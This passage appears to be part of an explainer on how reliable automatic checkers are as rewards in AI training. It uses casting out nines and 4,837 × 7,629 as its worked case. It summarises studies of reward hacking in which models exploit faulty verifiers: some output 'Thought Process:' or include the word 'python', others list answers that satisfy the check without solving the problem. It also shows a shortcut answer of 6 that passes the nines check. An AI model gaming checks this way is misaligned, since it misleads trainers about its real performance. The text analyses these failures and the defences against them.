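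In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about plans for AI systems to take over AI safety research. Much of this research depends on judgements without clear criteria, such as what an experiment on one model implies about the next. They argue that training on human approval would leave mostly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, even if no AI system was trying to deceive anyone.

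A simple calculation shows when this would do harm. Suppose 10% of a tool's answers are wrong, 7% with mistakes the reviewer always notices and 3% with mistakes the reviewer never notices. This gives *f* = 0.3, as before. If training turns all the noticeable mistakes into right answers, accuracy rises to 97% but *f* rises to 1. The share of accepted answers that are right rises only from 96.6% to 96.8%. The user is no worse off, but the review no longer catches any mistakes. The user is worse off if training turns noticeable mistakes into hidden ones, as in the first example in this section.

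Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An AI system doing research, for example, might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Their paper is an argument rather than an empirical study, and they concede that many current errors are relatively easy to catch. Their main concern does not extend to tasks with clear criteria, such as proving a mathematical result.

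### Whether exact checks are safe to reward

Arithmetic has clear criteria for correctness. If training rewards a tool only when its answer is exactly right, making a wrong answer look better does not increase the reward. Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards relies on this.

There is good evidence that fixed rules are harder to exploit than a model acting as judge. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared the rewards that models earned during mathematical training with GPT-4o's verdicts on the same answers. The two stayed close when the checker was rule-based, but separated after about 450 training steps when it was a specially trained model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a worse case, in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:" because an AI judge accepted them.

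Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of such checkers. In mathematics, rule-based checkers mostly erred by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2, and at least 99% of the answers they accepted were right. But one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. It would have rewarded a tool for answering 36,901,472 to 4,837 × 7,629, which is 36,901,473.

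*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes a disagreement among researchers over whether training tolerates a checker's false acceptances or amplifies them. Gupta and Joshi reconcile many of the results by distinguishing random checker errors from those a model can learn to trigger.

On average, a right answer earns a reward of *s* and a wrong one earns *f*, so the advantage of being right is *s* − *f*. Random errors in the checker reduce this advantage, which usually slows learning. In one study, a model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems even though the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. Another model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

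A checker's error is far more dangerous when the model can trigger it at will. In another study, on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model ended up getting 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% when the checker had no such fault. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this drop, because using it gave the model too little advantage.

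### Casting out nines as a reward

Casting out nines strongly favors right answers over errors unrelated to the number 9, for which *s* − *f* is 8/9, but a tool could pass the check every time without multiplying the original numbers. For 4,837 × 7,629, the check accepts every number whose digits reduce to 6, including 6 itself. The tool could reduce the two numbers to 4 and 6, multiply them to get 24, reduce that to 6 and give 6 as its answer.

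The shortcut adds the most reward on problems that the tool cannot do. Suppose the tool gets only 5% of products of two 20-digit numbers right. Attempting the multiplication would earn a reward about 16% of the time, for the 5% of answers that are right and a ninth of the rest. The shortcut would earn one every time. On small products that the tool always gets right, the shortcut would gain nothing.

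A model might never try this trick during training, but models have found similar ones. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that required a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with automatic checks often listed each train's direction instead, and passed because the checker tested only the directions. Models without that training did not do this.

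Adding more fixed checks makes it harder for a tool to earn the reward without finding the product, but does not prevent it. The bounds, last-digit, nines and elevens checks together still accept 1,262 eight-digit answers to 4,837 × 7,629. A tool could construct one of these and earn the same reward as for the correct answer.

A random modulus works much better. If the trainer picks a new large prime at random after each answer, wrong products almost never pass, so even a tool with a 5% chance of being right would do far better by attempting the multiplication. An even simpler check is to calculate the product on an ordinary computer and compare every digit, provided the comparison has no fault like the one that accepted answers off by one.

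Developers can look for such faults before training begins, so that they don't have to wait to see what a model learns to exploit. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing the checker for wrong answers that it accepts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues weakened an exact checker in seven ways and trained models against each version. They report that an audit of the checker combined with a short trial run predicted what kind of failure would follow.

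A rising reward during training is not enough to show that the tool is improving. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes conditions under which the reward rises while correctness falls, and finds in simple simulated tasks that auditing answers can reduce the problem. The audit has to use a different, stronger check than the one used for rewards. If a trainer used casting out nines for both, a tool that answered 6 to 4,837 × 7,629 would earn the reward and pass the audit.
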